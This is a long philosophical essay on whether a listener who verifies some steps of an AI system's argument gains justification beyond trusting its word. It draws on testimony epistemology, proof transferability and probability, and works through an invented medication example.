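# Partly checkable arguments: does verifying some steps justify more than taking a source's word?

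## What can a listener check in an argument, and what is left to trust?

In an argument, some statements, the premises, support another, the conclusion. Listeners can often verify parts of an argument but have to leave the rest unchecked. A juror can read the contract that an accountant cites in court but cannot redo the accountant's audit. Someone reading a mathematical proof may follow the algebra but be unable to check a result from a field she never studied. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the grounds for belief, have written extensively about what such people may reasonably believe.

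AI systems have made partly checkable arguments common. A large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a request, usually gives premises, figures and intermediate conclusions along with its answer. The person who asked can check some of these but not others. Her belief in the answer might then rest on the reasons in the argument, on trust in the system, or on both. Being able to check some steps may not leave her better off than a plain answer would, because the steps she can check may have little to do with the ones most likely to be wrong.

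### Believing for reasons and believing on someone's word

Suppose a hiker wants to catch the last bus from a village. She reads on the timetable that the bus leaves at six, measures an hour's walk on her map, and concludes that she has to set out by five. Her companion asks the innkeeper, who tells him to set out by five. They hold the same belief, and both may well know that it is true, but different things could go wrong for them. If the innkeeper turns out to be unreliable, the hiker still has her reasons for leaving by five. If a driver offers them a lift, she can see that they can leave later, but her companion can't, because he doesn't know how much of the innkeeper's advice was about the walking.

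The companion relies on testimony, meaning that he accepts a statement because the source made it. Testimony is bare when the source states a conclusion and offers no argument for it. A very large share of anyone's beliefs comes from testimony. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's point that many people have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood, or made any of the observations that show the lights in the sky are distant bodies. The entry calls the resulting worry the "Vulnerability problem". The listener seems to have no ground beyond the speaker's word, and speakers lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly. Sperber et al. (2010), who study how vigilant people are about what others tell them, think the danger lies more in speakers' interests and honesty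 than in their competence.

The earlier entry isolates the problem with a "null setting", in which the speaker is a stranger with no special expertise or professional duty, nobody else corroborates the statement, and the statement is brief. Brevity matters because the parts of a longer speech can support one another. An AI's argument differs from the null setting because it is long enough for its parts to support or contradict one another, and the listener can check some of them herself.

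The entry also distinguishes the original source of a belief from the source that sustains it. For example, Mary mentions that Joan is in Arkansas, and then a postcard arrives from Joan with an Arkansas postmark. The belief began with Mary's word but now hardly depends on it. Likewise, someone who hears a claim from an AI and then verifies it hardly depends on the AI's word, at least for that claim.

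Philosophers disagree about how bare testimony can justify a belief. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately come from sources other than testimony. On this view, testimony justifies beliefs only through perception, memory and inference. Global reductionists require reasons to think that people's statements are generally reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Non-reductionists hold that a listener has a presumptive right to believe what a speaker tells her, and that she loses it only if she has a reason to think the statement false or unlikely to be true (a defeater) and nothing else cancels that reason.

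The standard objection to local reductionism is that a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the reply, though she knows next to nothing about him. Local reductionism has trouble explaining why. The standard objection to non-reductionism is that someone reading an anonymous blog seems to have no such justification, even though she has no particular reason for doubt. Hybrid views try to avoid both problems, for instance by requiring the listener to have only enough reason that her reliance isn't irrational, and also requiring that the speaker actually be reliable. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers in both camps count testimony as an important source of knowledge and disagree about how and when it supplies any.

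For someone weighing an AI's argument, the choice between the theories matters less than it may seem, because on either one, evidence about the speaker can greatly change how far a listener is justified in believing them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes a driver who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver has some justification for believing the descriptions, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A false step in an AI's argument can have a similar effect, though usually a weaker one. On the reductionist theory, it weakens the listener's positive reasons for trust, and on the non-reductionist theory, it is a defeater.

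Some philosophers deny that a machine can give testimony at all. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action, that only a moral agent can give reasons by such actions, and that nobody can therefore hold a machine to account for the worth of what it outputs. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, starts from the practical problem that people already have to decide which AI systems to rely on, much as they decide among human experts, and holds that social epistemology needs concepts that fit the case. The two positions are partly compatible because the first concerns speakers and the second concerns hearers. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) observes that the dispute between reductionists and their opponents is about what must be true of hearers, while the question whether a machine can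 assert anything is about speakers. Whether or not a machine can assert anything, the hearer must still decide if a sentence's coming from that source is a reason to believe it.

The objection from accountability is partly right, though. When a person gives false testimony, others disapprove and expect an apology or an excuse, which gives listeners a reason to think that people take some care. If nobody answers for the machine's sentence, the listener lacks that reason and needs others.

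### Goldman's two distinctions

Goldman's paper is about a layperson, whom he calls the novice, faced with two experts who contradict each other. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind, and Goldman wanted to find out what evidence the novice can have. He lists five possible sources, among them the experts' track records, and begins with the experts' arguments.

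He divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to tell whether they are true, either when she hears them or later. In a footnote he adds that a statement can be esoteric because the novice does not understand it, usually because she lacks the vocabulary, or because she understands it but still cannot assess it. He presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of most expert arguments.

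Even if the novice could verify every premise, Goldman thinks she would still be badly placed to judge whether the premises support the conclusion, and how strongly. The expert will claim that the support is strong, and a rival will often deny it. An argument's steps therefore include every premise and inference on which the conclusion depends, so a listener who has checked only the premises has left some steps unchecked.

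Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the listener's position. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but those in the streets of Santa Fe on that day will be able to check it without training.

Goldman also distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, she becomes justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion, and so becomes justified in believing the conclusion. The expert's endorsement may have helped her see this, but she now has the reasons herself. In indirect argumentative justification, she reasons from how the expert argued. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence an opponent raises, while the opponent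 never answers any of the first expert's evidence. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but she can see who is rebutting whom, and Goldman thinks she may take this as a sign, though not proof, that the first expert knows more. She infers superior expertise as the best explanation of the performance, and then infers from that expertise that the expert's conclusion is probably right. She does not need to share the expert's reasons to do this.

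Goldman regards this second route as delicate. He mentions quick and smooth replies as a further possible sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without it. Grundmann, in the later chapter *Experts*, is more doubtful. He writes that a quack may raise objections and answer quickly at least as well as a competent expert. Counting only good objections and correct answers would repair the test, but then a layperson would have to be an expert to apply it. Grundmann is no more hopeful about laypeople who go by which argument convinces them. On specialised questions they often have no idea what to think, and when they do have a view, it is not a reliable guide to the truth, since many true scientific theories strike laypeople as absurd.

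Grundmann's objection seems to apply especially to language models. A model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is very little evidence that it is right. Goldman's version of the indirect route also needs a second expert, whose silence makes the first seem more credible, and a person alone with a chatbot has no second expert. She can still verify some steps herself. If they hold up, that is some evidence that the source is reliable, and a better kind than fluency, because a fluent but careless source could fail the check.

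### An invented example

The following case is made up, medicines and numbers included. A patient takes two medicines, A and B, and asks an AI assistant whether there is anything she should raise at her next appointment. The assistant advises her to ask her doctor about replacing B with a third medicine, C, and gives eight steps:

1. She takes A and B.
2. According to the leaflet, patients with reduced kidney function should not take the two together.
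3. Her last kidney result was 41.
4. 41 is below the limit printed in the leaflet.
5. Taking A and B together triples the risk of bleeding.
6. C has no such interaction with A.
7. C works as well as B.
8. Nothing else in her case outweighs these considerations.

She is at home, with the boxes in the cupboard and the laboratory's letter in a drawer. Steps 1 to 4 are checkable for her, meaning that she can verify them with the skill, time and tools she has. Steps 5 to 8 are trusted steps, meaning that if she accepts them, she does so only because the assistant asserted them. Goldman would call the first four exoteric for her and the last four esoteric. But this division leaves out a lot, because a listener can fail or succeed in evaluating a step in several ways.

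### How far a listener can evaluate a step

A listener is in the worst position when she does not understand the step. If the assistant had written, in place of step 5, that B inhibits the enzyme that clears A, a listener who did not know what an enzyme is, or what "clears" means here, could not say what would make the sentence false. She can ask for a translation, which AI systems are good at supplying, but it moves her up only one place. She knows every word in "The pair triples the risk of bleeding", but she is no more able to assess it than she was the claim about the enzyme. She could easily mistake the relief of understanding a claim for a reason to believe it.

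She can look up steps 2 and 3 by finding the paragraph on combinations in the leaflet and reading the figure in the laboratory's letter. This checks the assistant, which might have confused B with a medicine of a similar name or made up the warning. She still relies on testimony, but now she takes the manufacturer's word about the combination and the laboratory's word about her blood, and she has better reason to trust them than the assistant. If the assistant drew step 2 from the same leaflet, the match shows that it reproduced the text correctly but adds no support for the warning itself.

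In step 4, she has to compare 41 with the printed limit. She can do this in her head, relying on others only for the two numbers. Recomputing is the most complete check available to a layperson, but it tends to cover the smallest part of an argument, and here the comparison was never in doubt.

After settling the premises as far as possible, she still has to judge the inferences, one of which she can check herself. If the leaflet advises against the pair for people with a result below a certain limit, and she takes the pair and has such a result, then she has something to raise with her doctor. She can reach that conclusion from steps 1 to 4 alone, but those steps don't support C.

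The inference from step 5 illustrates Goldman's claim that the novice is ill-placed to assess support. Suppose that tripling is exactly right. If 1 patient in 1,000 on A alone has a serious bleed in a year, the pair raises this to 3 in 1,000, which means 2 additional bleeds for every 1,000 patients. If the starting figure is 20 in 1,000, the pair raises it to 60, which means 40 additional bleeds. "Triples" is true in both cases, but it is twenty times as strong a reason to change a treatment that works in the second case as in the first. A patient who does not know the starting figure cannot tell which case she is in, and she may not notice that she needs the figure.

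Finally, step 8 asserts that the argument leaves nothing out. Replying to Hardwig, Goldman grants that a novice usually does not know many of the defeaters that bear on an expert's argument, or the further facts that would defeat those defeaters. At step 5 she lacks evidence for a definite claim, whereas at step 8 she does not know which claims to look for.

These positions are ordered roughly by how much a listener must already know. Reading a leaflet takes little knowledge, while judging completeness takes something close to a command of the subject. The order is not strict, because a person may be able to recompute a figure she does not understand, and someone trained in logic may see that an inference fails even though she cannot assess any of its premises.

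### The same step for different listeners

Not everyone has to take step 5 on trust. A pharmacist with a reference work on drug interactions can look it up in a minute. Which steps can be checked depends on the listener, the documents at hand and the time of day, as the table shows for four listeners to the same invented argument.

| Step | Patient in a waiting room, no papers | Patient at home with leaflet and letter | Pharmacist with a reference work on interactions | Doctor with her record and the same reference work |
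|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She takes A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the dispensing record | Yes |
| 2. The leaflet's warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Result of 41 | Only from memory | Yes | Only if she brings the letter | Yes |
| 4. 41 is below the limit | No | Yes | Once the result is known | Yes |
| 5. Triple risk of bleeding | No | No | Yes, as far as the reference goes | Yes, as far as the reference goes |
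| 6. C has no such interaction | No | No | Yes, as far as the reference goes | Yes, as far as the reference goes |
| 7. C works as well | No | No | In part | For the most part |
| 8. Nothing outweighs this | No | No | In small part | In part |

An AI system therefore cannot make an argument equally checkable in every situation. A patient at home can verify four steps in the same eight sentences, while a patient in the waiting room can verify only one. A designer could help by providing more tools, such as a photograph of the relevant paragraph of the leaflet, but the listener would then have to trust the photograph.

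Goldman's eclipse example suggests that a patient person can also wait for steps to become exoteric. Grundmann gives the similar example of a comet that astronomers predict and everybody later sees, but adds that many predictions are confirmed only in laboratories, by results that laypeople could not interpret. If B and C treat something that the patient can measure at home, such as blood pressure, a few months on C will tell her something about step 7, at least in her own case. Waiting will not help her check step 5. Using the lower of the two starting figures, if she stays on A and B for a year and the assistant is right about the tripling, she has a 99.7 per cent chance of avoiding a serious bleed. If the assistant is wrong and the pair adds no risk at all, her chance is 99.9 per cent. A year without bleeding is almost equally likely either way, so it tells her almost nothing about whether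 the assistant is right. Many of the medical claims that people most want to check are about small risks like this, and one person's experience gives very little evidence about them.

### What an argument leaves out

A false premise is stated in the argument, so a listener can look for evidence about it or ask somebody else about it. To find an omission, she has to construct a fuller argument herself and compare the two. Omissions are therefore generally the hardest faults to check, and a listener who verifies only what is stated, however carefully, will not find them.

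The eight steps contain such a gap. The leaflet's warning is about taking A and B together, so replacing either one would end the combination, and a lower dose of one of them might also be enough. The steps leave out these alternatives, so all eight could be true and it might still be better to change A. A reader can go through the list several times without noticing the gap, because each step is about B, C, or A and B together.

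Evidence suggests that omissions are common in medical advice from AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for rating the potential for harm in AI recommendations. The cases come from real electronic consultations in which physicians put questions to specialists at an academic medical centre. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automating such ratings, gives the benchmark's main results for 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools that retrieve medical sources. Their recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions.

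These figures measure how often omissions occur, not how hard they are to spot. The "up to" figure is the highest rate, so other systems did better. The method does give some evidence of difficulty, because physicians made the judgements, in 12,747 annotations across ten specialties, and a recommendation that lacks a needed test or referral can look complete to a patient. If the severe errors in an AI's medical argument are distributed in anything like this way, a patient who checks only the sentences in front of her is looking where only a minority of them occur.

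Medical expertise is not always enough to check that the argument is complete, because completeness also depends on facts about the case. Suppose the patient had a stomach ulcer fifteen years ago, in another country, and C is unsafe for people who have had one. She knows about the ulcer but not that it matters, while her doctor knows that ulcers matter with C but finds none in her record. The assistant is in the doctor's position, because it has only what she typed. Neither she nor the doctor can verify step 8 alone, but together they might do so in a minute if one of them thought to ask the right question.

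Omissions are easy to find when someone has already listed what should be included. A person who has collected prescriptions for years knows that pharmacists ask about allergies and other medicines. If the assistant recommended C without asking about either, she can notice that without knowing any pharmacology, but she will not know whether her answers would have changed its advice.

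## If some steps are taken on trust, what does the conclusion rest on?

Suppose a listener has verified half the steps of an argument and accepted the rest because the source asserted them. The conclusion follows only from all the steps together. Without the source's word, she would have only part of an argument, which may give the conclusion no support at all. It may therefore seem that she believes it on trust, just as if she had heard only the conclusion.

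### Hardwig's chain of experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, provides the best material for this view, although he aimed to show that trust in experts is rational. He imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layman, B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig thinks B may then rationally believe p, even if B could not follow A's reasons on hearing them. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, since no one could master more than a little of the evidence.

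He also thinks that B's reasons are odd. They are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, but Hardwig denies that this makes them evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before. If each person in a chain cites somebody else, the chain has to end with someone who did the work.

He then describes a group of five people:

- A knows m.
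- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and knows for himself that if m is true, o is true.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and knows for himself that if n and o are true, p is true.
- E knows that D knows p.

D is much like someone who has partly checked an AI's argument, because he can vouch for the final inference himself but takes both premises from others. E has checked nothing. Yet Hardwig offers the same two answers to whether D and E know p. Each may know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or neither may be entitled to say "I know", and only the community of five knows p. Both answers put D in the same class as E despite his work, so on this all-or-nothing view, one trusted step makes the whole conclusion a matter of trust.

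Hardwig takes the chain from a real case, a physics article with 99 authors on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles, and he reproduces its first page. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. He points out that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. If knowing a result meant having checked every step, none of the 99 would know their own result.

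The example shows that scientists rely on one another for steps they could never verify. It is weaker support for treating D and E alike, because D knows that p depends on n, while E has never heard of n. Suppose B turns out to have invented n. D can see at once that p has lost its support, whereas E will go on believing p until somebody tells him to stop. If a more careful colleague then establishes n properly, D can return to believing p without asking anyone about p. The hiker and her companion from the previous section differ in the same way. She took the time of the last bus from a printed timetable, so on the all-or-nothing view she set out by five on trust, just as he did. That view leaves out a difference that matters to both of them when a driver offers them a lift.

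### Trust in narrower claims

Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p also looks too strong. When B learns that A has evidence for p, B's own evidence grows, even though the total evidence that people hold for p does not. For example, someone who learns that a reliable friend saw the train leave has gained evidence that it left. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi 2007) rejects the no-evidence thesis for a related reason. Almassi thinks philosophers can accept Hardwig's point about how much experts depend on one another without the paradoxes that the thesis brings. Hardwig partly anticipated this objection, saying in a footnote that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's.

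Goldman objects to a different claim, from Hardwig's 1991 paper, that trust in experts is blind. He argues that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons, R, may have other reasons, R\*, for believing that the expert has good reasons. The 1985 formula already allows for R\*, since it assumes that B has good reasons for relying on A. Goldman complains that Hardwig pays little attention to how a novice might get such reasons, but he doesn't claim that they are always available or easy to get.

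A listener's reasons for trusting a source can differ from step to step. She may have excellent reasons to think that an AI system reproduces textbook chemistry correctly, but very poor reasons to think that it knows the opening hours of a clinic in her town. If an argument uses both kinds of claim, she can trust the chemistry and phone the clinic to check its hours. If the system had stated only its conclusion, she would have had to judge its reliability on the whole question at once, and she might not have known that the conclusion depended on the opening hours.

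This supports a mixed view, on which the listener's belief rests partly on her own reasons and partly on trust in particular claims that are narrower than the conclusion. A defender of the all-or-nothing view will answer that every step is necessary, so the conclusion stands or falls with the least reliable one. The argument does fail if the trusted step is false, but it doesn't follow that the listener relied on trust for everything, since she has her own reasons for the steps she checked.

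A more serious weakness of the mixed view is that it treats steps as if they were comparable in size. A speaker can divide an argument so that the listener verifies nine trivial steps and trusts a tenth step that contains the entire conclusion. Counting steps would imply that this belief rests nine-tenths on reasons. So a mixed view needs some way to measure the trusted part other than counting steps.

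### Relying on memory and relying on other people

Anyone who works through a long proof relies on steps she isn't checking at the time. At step 40 she uses step 3, which she verified an hour ago and now only remembers verifying. If relying on one such step made her belief in the conclusion a matter of trust, a long proof could never give anyone more than trust in her earlier self.

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Burge starts from this problem, which he finds in Descartes. He sets aside the question of certainty but holds that someone who completes a long deduction has demonstrative knowledge of the conclusion. This knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not draw on particular sense experiences. Burge says that reliance on memory "does not even add to the justificational force" of the deduction (quoted in De Toffoli 2021, *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*).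 Memory keeps the earlier steps available, together with whatever justification they had.

Burge then extends the idea from memory to other people. His Acceptance Principle is a form of non-reductionism, so the listener needs no positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. She has to hear the message, but on his account hearing, like a diagram in geometry, brings the proposition to mind and adds nothing to the justification. If he is right, a mathematician who takes one lemma (an intermediate result) from a colleague may have the same kind of knowledge of the theorem as if she had proved the lemma herself.

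Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, compare relying on testimony with using a diagram to grasp a proof. Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben then gets evidence that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his justification for believing in the stop sign. Suppose instead that somebody grasps a proof of Pythagoras' theorem with the help of a diagram, and later learns that she hallucinated the diagram. On the traditional view of geometry, she loses no justification, because the proof is as good as it was. Ben's belief therefore depends on Mary having actually said it, which he knows by perception. The paper also compares learning the time from Mary with learning it from a clock. In both cases Ben perceives a conventional sign and forms a belief without conscious inference, and nobody would call what he learns from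 the clock a priori.

Their objection seems right about testimony, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about memory, and they are willing to treat memory like testimony instead. According to Lawlor's (2002) summary of their argument in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, memory reconstructs what it recalls, and so brings an empirical element into long proofs as well. If so, the person at step 40 and the person who borrows a lemma both depend on a source that might have been wrong.

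A listener judging an AI's argument can leave much of this dispute unsettled. Burge is describing the knowledge she gets when the source really does have a justification to pass on, but she can't tell whether it does. Goldman makes this point about two experts who disagree: a listener choosing between them cannot appeal to justifications that exist only in their heads. Burge allows that the listener also has a justification of her own, which he calls "proprietary", and that the quality of the speaker's justification does not affect it. Her own justification determines how firmly she should believe the conclusion. Two listeners who hear the same words from sources that look equally trustworthy should be equally confident, even if one source has a proof and the other is guessing.

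### Steps that somebody could check

The philosopher Don Fallis has argued that the rules about trust in mathematics, where one would expect them to be strictest, are hard to make sense of. His example is a test of whether a number is prime, that is, divisible only by 1 and itself. Each round of the test picks a smaller number at random and makes a quick calculation with the pair. A prime number always passes. If the number isn't prime, at most a quarter of the possible picks will let it pass, so it has less than one chance in a billion of passing fifteen rounds. Mathematicians still don't accept a long run of passes as a proof that the number is prime.

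*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) recounts examples from Fallis's papers of mathematicians accepting much less reliable proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of a part of algebra) runs to about 10,000 pages by dozens of people, and almost certainly contains invalid steps. Mathematicians also leave gaps in published proofs on purpose. Gödel's proof of his second incompleteness theorem, one of the best-known results in logic, relied on the claim that a formal system could reproduce the proof of his first. He never carried out that reproduction, and decades passed before anyone published a complete proof. Fallis concludes that no difference in certainty or completeness explains why mathematicians reject the random test.

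Easwaran grants him all of this and proposes a different criterion, transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion by considering the steps alone, without knowing how the author produced them. Gappy proofs can be transferable, because an expert sees how to fill the gaps. The random test is not, because even if the author printed all her picks and calculations and a reader redid every calculation, he would still have to trust that she picked the numbers at random. For many numbers that are not prime, someone who looked could find a hundred picks that let the number pass, with every calculation correct.

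Jeffrey Jackson, a computer scientist, thinks the criterion is unfair. In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009), he points out that readers of ordinary proofs fill in steps in their own ways. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. If that is acceptable, a reader of the random test may run it with her own numbers, and then she doesn't have to take anyone's word. Easwaran had already answered this reply by saying that such a reader has a new piece of evidence and has not received the author's proof. That may be a good reason for a journal to treat the random test differently from an ordinary proof. For the individual reader, though, Jackson seems to be right, because she can settle the claim without the author, and that is what matters to her.

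Easwaran accepts that mathematicians don't check everything. A specialist in one field will stop work on a side question when a specialist in another tells her that the usual axioms can't settle it. For very long proofs, every reader may have to take some part on testimony. But he claims that no one has to take any particular step on testimony, since any expert who wants to check it can.

Experts do not always check every step of a proof. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* collects evidence about referees, the mathematicians who assess articles for journals. In a survey of journal editors by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, about half said that a referee should check some of a paper's arguments in detail, but not necessarily all of them. The seven mathematicians whom Line Andersen interviewed about their refereeing said that they compare the outline of a proof with what they already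 know, and usually go line by line only through the parts they find surprising or suspicious.

D'Alessandro argues that mathematicians go further and accept proofs containing errors that take an expert real work to find and repair. He cites Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. The mathematicians who worked through them found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but could fix them all with Perelman's own methods, and Perelman got the credit. D'Alessandro therefore keeps one part of transferability, that a competent reader could in principle check each step, and drops the other, that the text contain everything needed to convince her. In his view, a proof is good enough if it is right in outline and the community could repair its errors.

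An argument that anyone can check gives its conclusion little support until someone checks it. Max Dehn published an argument in 1910 for a result about surfaces in three-dimensional space, and others used the result to prove more. Any topologist could have found the serious gap in his argument, but Hellmuth Kneser found it only in 1929. The first correct proof came in 1957. De Toffoli, who tells this story, suggests measuring a proof's standing by how many people have accepted it after checking it themselves, and for how long. People who accept it because others do don't count toward this measure.

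This is a bad sign for arguments that an AI writes for one person. An expert could check every step of such an argument, and it might pass Easwaran's test perfectly. But unlike a theorem that mathematicians have used for thirty years, it has had only one reader, and she isn't an expert. She gains from its transferability only if she takes a step to somebody who can check it. The layout of the argument gives her a short question to ask. A pharmacist who has no time to review a whole recommendation may have time to say whether one medicine triples the risk of another.

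Hardwig observes that the suspicion of bias or bad faith counts for more with a layperson than among experts, because experts can test one another's arguments and will catch cheats. A mathematician who writes for other mathematicians has reason to fear being caught, and her readers benefit from that fear even when they skip the checking. A lay reader of a private answer can't count on that benefit.

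### The arithmetic of trusted steps

None of these positions gives a number, and the mixed view needs one. Let U stand for the claim that all the trusted steps are true, and C for the conclusion. Suppose that the listener has verified the checkable steps beyond reasonable doubt, and that all the steps together entail C. Either U is true or it isn't. If it is, C must be true. If it isn't, C may still be true for some other reason. Her confidence in C should therefore be

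P(C) = P(U) + P(not U) × P(C given not U).

Suppose a listener takes four steps on trust, each with a probability of 0.95, and the steps are independent, so learning that one is true would not change her probability for the others. Then P(U) is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If C has an even chance of being true when U fails, P(C) is 0.81 plus half of 0.19, or about 0.91. If she would have given C a probability of 0.90 on the source's word alone, the argument has barely raised it. With eight such steps, P(C) would be about 0.83, which is lower than 0.90.

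The result depends on three assumptions, and it helps to see how far each one can move it.

The steps are probably not independent when the same source supplies them all, because a system that has misread the question is likely to get several wrong at once. P(U) is at least 0.80 however the failures are related, since four steps that each have a 0.05 chance of failing have at most a 0.20 chance that any of them fails. If the failures always came together, P(U) would be 0.95. With the same even chance as before, P(C) lies between 0.90 and 0.975, and assuming independence gives a value close to the bottom of that range.

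The assumption of an even chance is easy to overlook and can be badly wrong. It's reasonable if C is one of two options. But if C is one of ten treatments and the source's reasons for choosing it have failed, 0.1 is a fairer figure, and with independent steps P(C) drops to 0.83. By contrast, a conclusion that was likely anyway remains likely even if a bad argument for it fails. Whatever the figure, P(C) can't fall below P(U). Easwaran mentions the general rule that, on the standard theory, a rational person is at least as confident in the conclusion of a valid argument as in all its premises taken together.

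The most damaging assumption is that the steps entail C. Practical advice rarely follows strictly from the reasons given for it, because other considerations may count against it. To make the inference valid, the listener has to add the premise that nothing else matters, which is usually the step she has least reason to believe. If one of the four trusted steps is of this sort and deserves a probability of only 0.80, P(U) falls to 0.69, and P(C) falls to 0.84 if we again give C an even chance when U is false.

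An argument can leave a reader less confident than the bare conclusion did, because her 0.90 confidence in the bare conclusion already included a guess about the source's grounds. Once she sees them, she may find them worse than she had supposed. She can't expect in advance that arguments will raise her confidence on average, because then she should have been more confident to begin with. Suppose that 90 of a source's 100 bare conclusions are true. When she hears the arguments, 80 of them might leave her at 0.95 and the other 20 at 0.70. That makes 76 true conclusions in the first group and 14 in the second, which is still 90 in total, but she now knows which 20 to be more careful with.

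### How much easier are the trusted steps to accept?

Arguments that leave a single step on trust can differ greatly in how much the listener must take from the source. Suppose an assistant tells a patient that her kidney result is 41, that a patient with a result of 41 should switch medicines, and that she should therefore switch. She checks the laboratory's letter and confirms that the figure is 41. Now that she knows this, "if your result is 41, you should switch" is true in exactly the cases where "you should switch" is true. If the trusted step is false, so is the conclusion, and the formula above reduces to P(C) = P(C). Her check has ruled out that the assistant misread the letter, but she must still take the assistant's word for everything else, as she would if it had only told her to switch.

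In the other argument, a woman with a heavy cold asks whether she can take another dose of a remedy. The assistant says she has already passed the daily limit for paracetamol, which the box gives as 4,000 mg. She has taken six 500 mg tablets and two 1,000 mg sachets, a total of 5,000 mg. She can read the doses and the limit on the packaging and do the sum herself. The only thing she might need to take on trust is that paracetamol from a sachet counts towards the same limit as paracetamol from a tablet. Many pharmacists and doctors act on that claim, and she would probably have believed it if she had thought about it.

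The arguments are easier to compare if we separate what the listener could believe without giving the source's word any weight from what she believes once she does. The figures in the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that she initially gives the conclusion a probability of 0.20 and that the source is five times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, which is a fairly modest degree of reliability. In the third row, the argument has four independent steps taken on trust, each of which seems 80 per cent likely to her before she counts the source's word, and the conclusion has a 0.1 chance of being true if any of them fails.

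| What the listener hears | Confidence in the conclusion, giving the source's word no weight | Confidence, counting the source's word |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion alone | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| A figure she verifies, and "if that is the figure, you should switch" | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Several steps she verifies, and four that look 80 per cent likely to her | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| The paracetamol sum, with one trusted step that looks 98 per cent likely to her | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |

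The middle column does not show 0.20 in every row, as it would if the all-or-nothing view were right about how much support she has. The differences measure how much of her belief rests on her own checking. In the third row, if she learned that the source was worthless, her confidence would fall to 0.47, while that of a person who had heard only the conclusion would fall to 0.20. The all-or-nothing view is still partly right, because a confidence of 0.47 does not justify simply believing the conclusion. She needs the source's word for that, and in this sense her belief still depends on trust.

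The third row also shows why an argument can be worth having from a source that isn't very good. The same weight of testimony raises the listener's confidence in the conclusion to 0.56 if she hears only the conclusion and to 0.84 if she hears the argument, because she then relies on the source only for steps she already found fairly plausible. The advantage disappears if she didn't find them plausible. For example, if each of the four steps starts at 0.5, the source's word raises each to 0.83, but the probability that all four are true is only 0.48. Her confidence in the conclusion is then 0.53, slightly lower than if she had heard the conclusion alone and asked the source about that.

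The value of checking part of an argument therefore depends on how much easier it is to accept all the trusted steps together than to accept the conclusion. It is no easier in the kidney example, but so much easier in the paracetamol example that the source hardly matters. Most arguments will fall somewhere in between. We can't judge this by counting the verified steps or by asking whether any trust remains, since some nearly always does.

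The answer is only as good as the listener's sense of what is plausible. If the four steps in the third row look 80 per cent likely to her because the wording is familiar, or because they resemble something she once read about a different medicine, the 0.47 is not justified support, and part of the gain over bare testimony is illusory. To justify her figure for a step, she needs evidence independent of the source, such as common experience, a textbook, or the practice of people who would notice if the step were wrong.

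The table also gives the source's word the same weight in every row, though the listener might reasonably give it more weight after finding some of the source's statements to be true. How much more depends on which steps she checked and how likely a careless source would have been to get them right.

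## How much does checking a few steps at random show?

Suppose an AI system gives a 40-step argument whose conclusion depends on every step. A listener has time to check only ten, so she picks ten at random and finds no errors in them. If the system makes mistakes but does not place them strategically, an error is as likely to be in a step she picks as in any other. Her ten clean steps are then some evidence about the other thirty, and she can use elementary probability to work out how much.

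### What ten random checks can miss

If exactly one step is wrong, her ten picks miss it with probability 30/40, or 75 per cent. If two are wrong, she misses both with probability 30/40 × 29/39, about 56 per cent. The chance of missing every error falls to about 30 per cent with four wrong steps and under 4 per cent with ten. Checking ten steps will therefore nearly always expose a source that gets a quarter of its steps wrong, but it will usually miss a single error.

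That would be good enough for many purposes. An inspector who tests ten light bulbs from a box of 40 wants to know whether the box is fit to sell, and one dead bulb doesn't make it unfit. But when an argument needs all its steps, one wrong step leaves the conclusion unsupported. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single error, a reader would have to check 38 of the 40 steps, so sampling would save almost no work.

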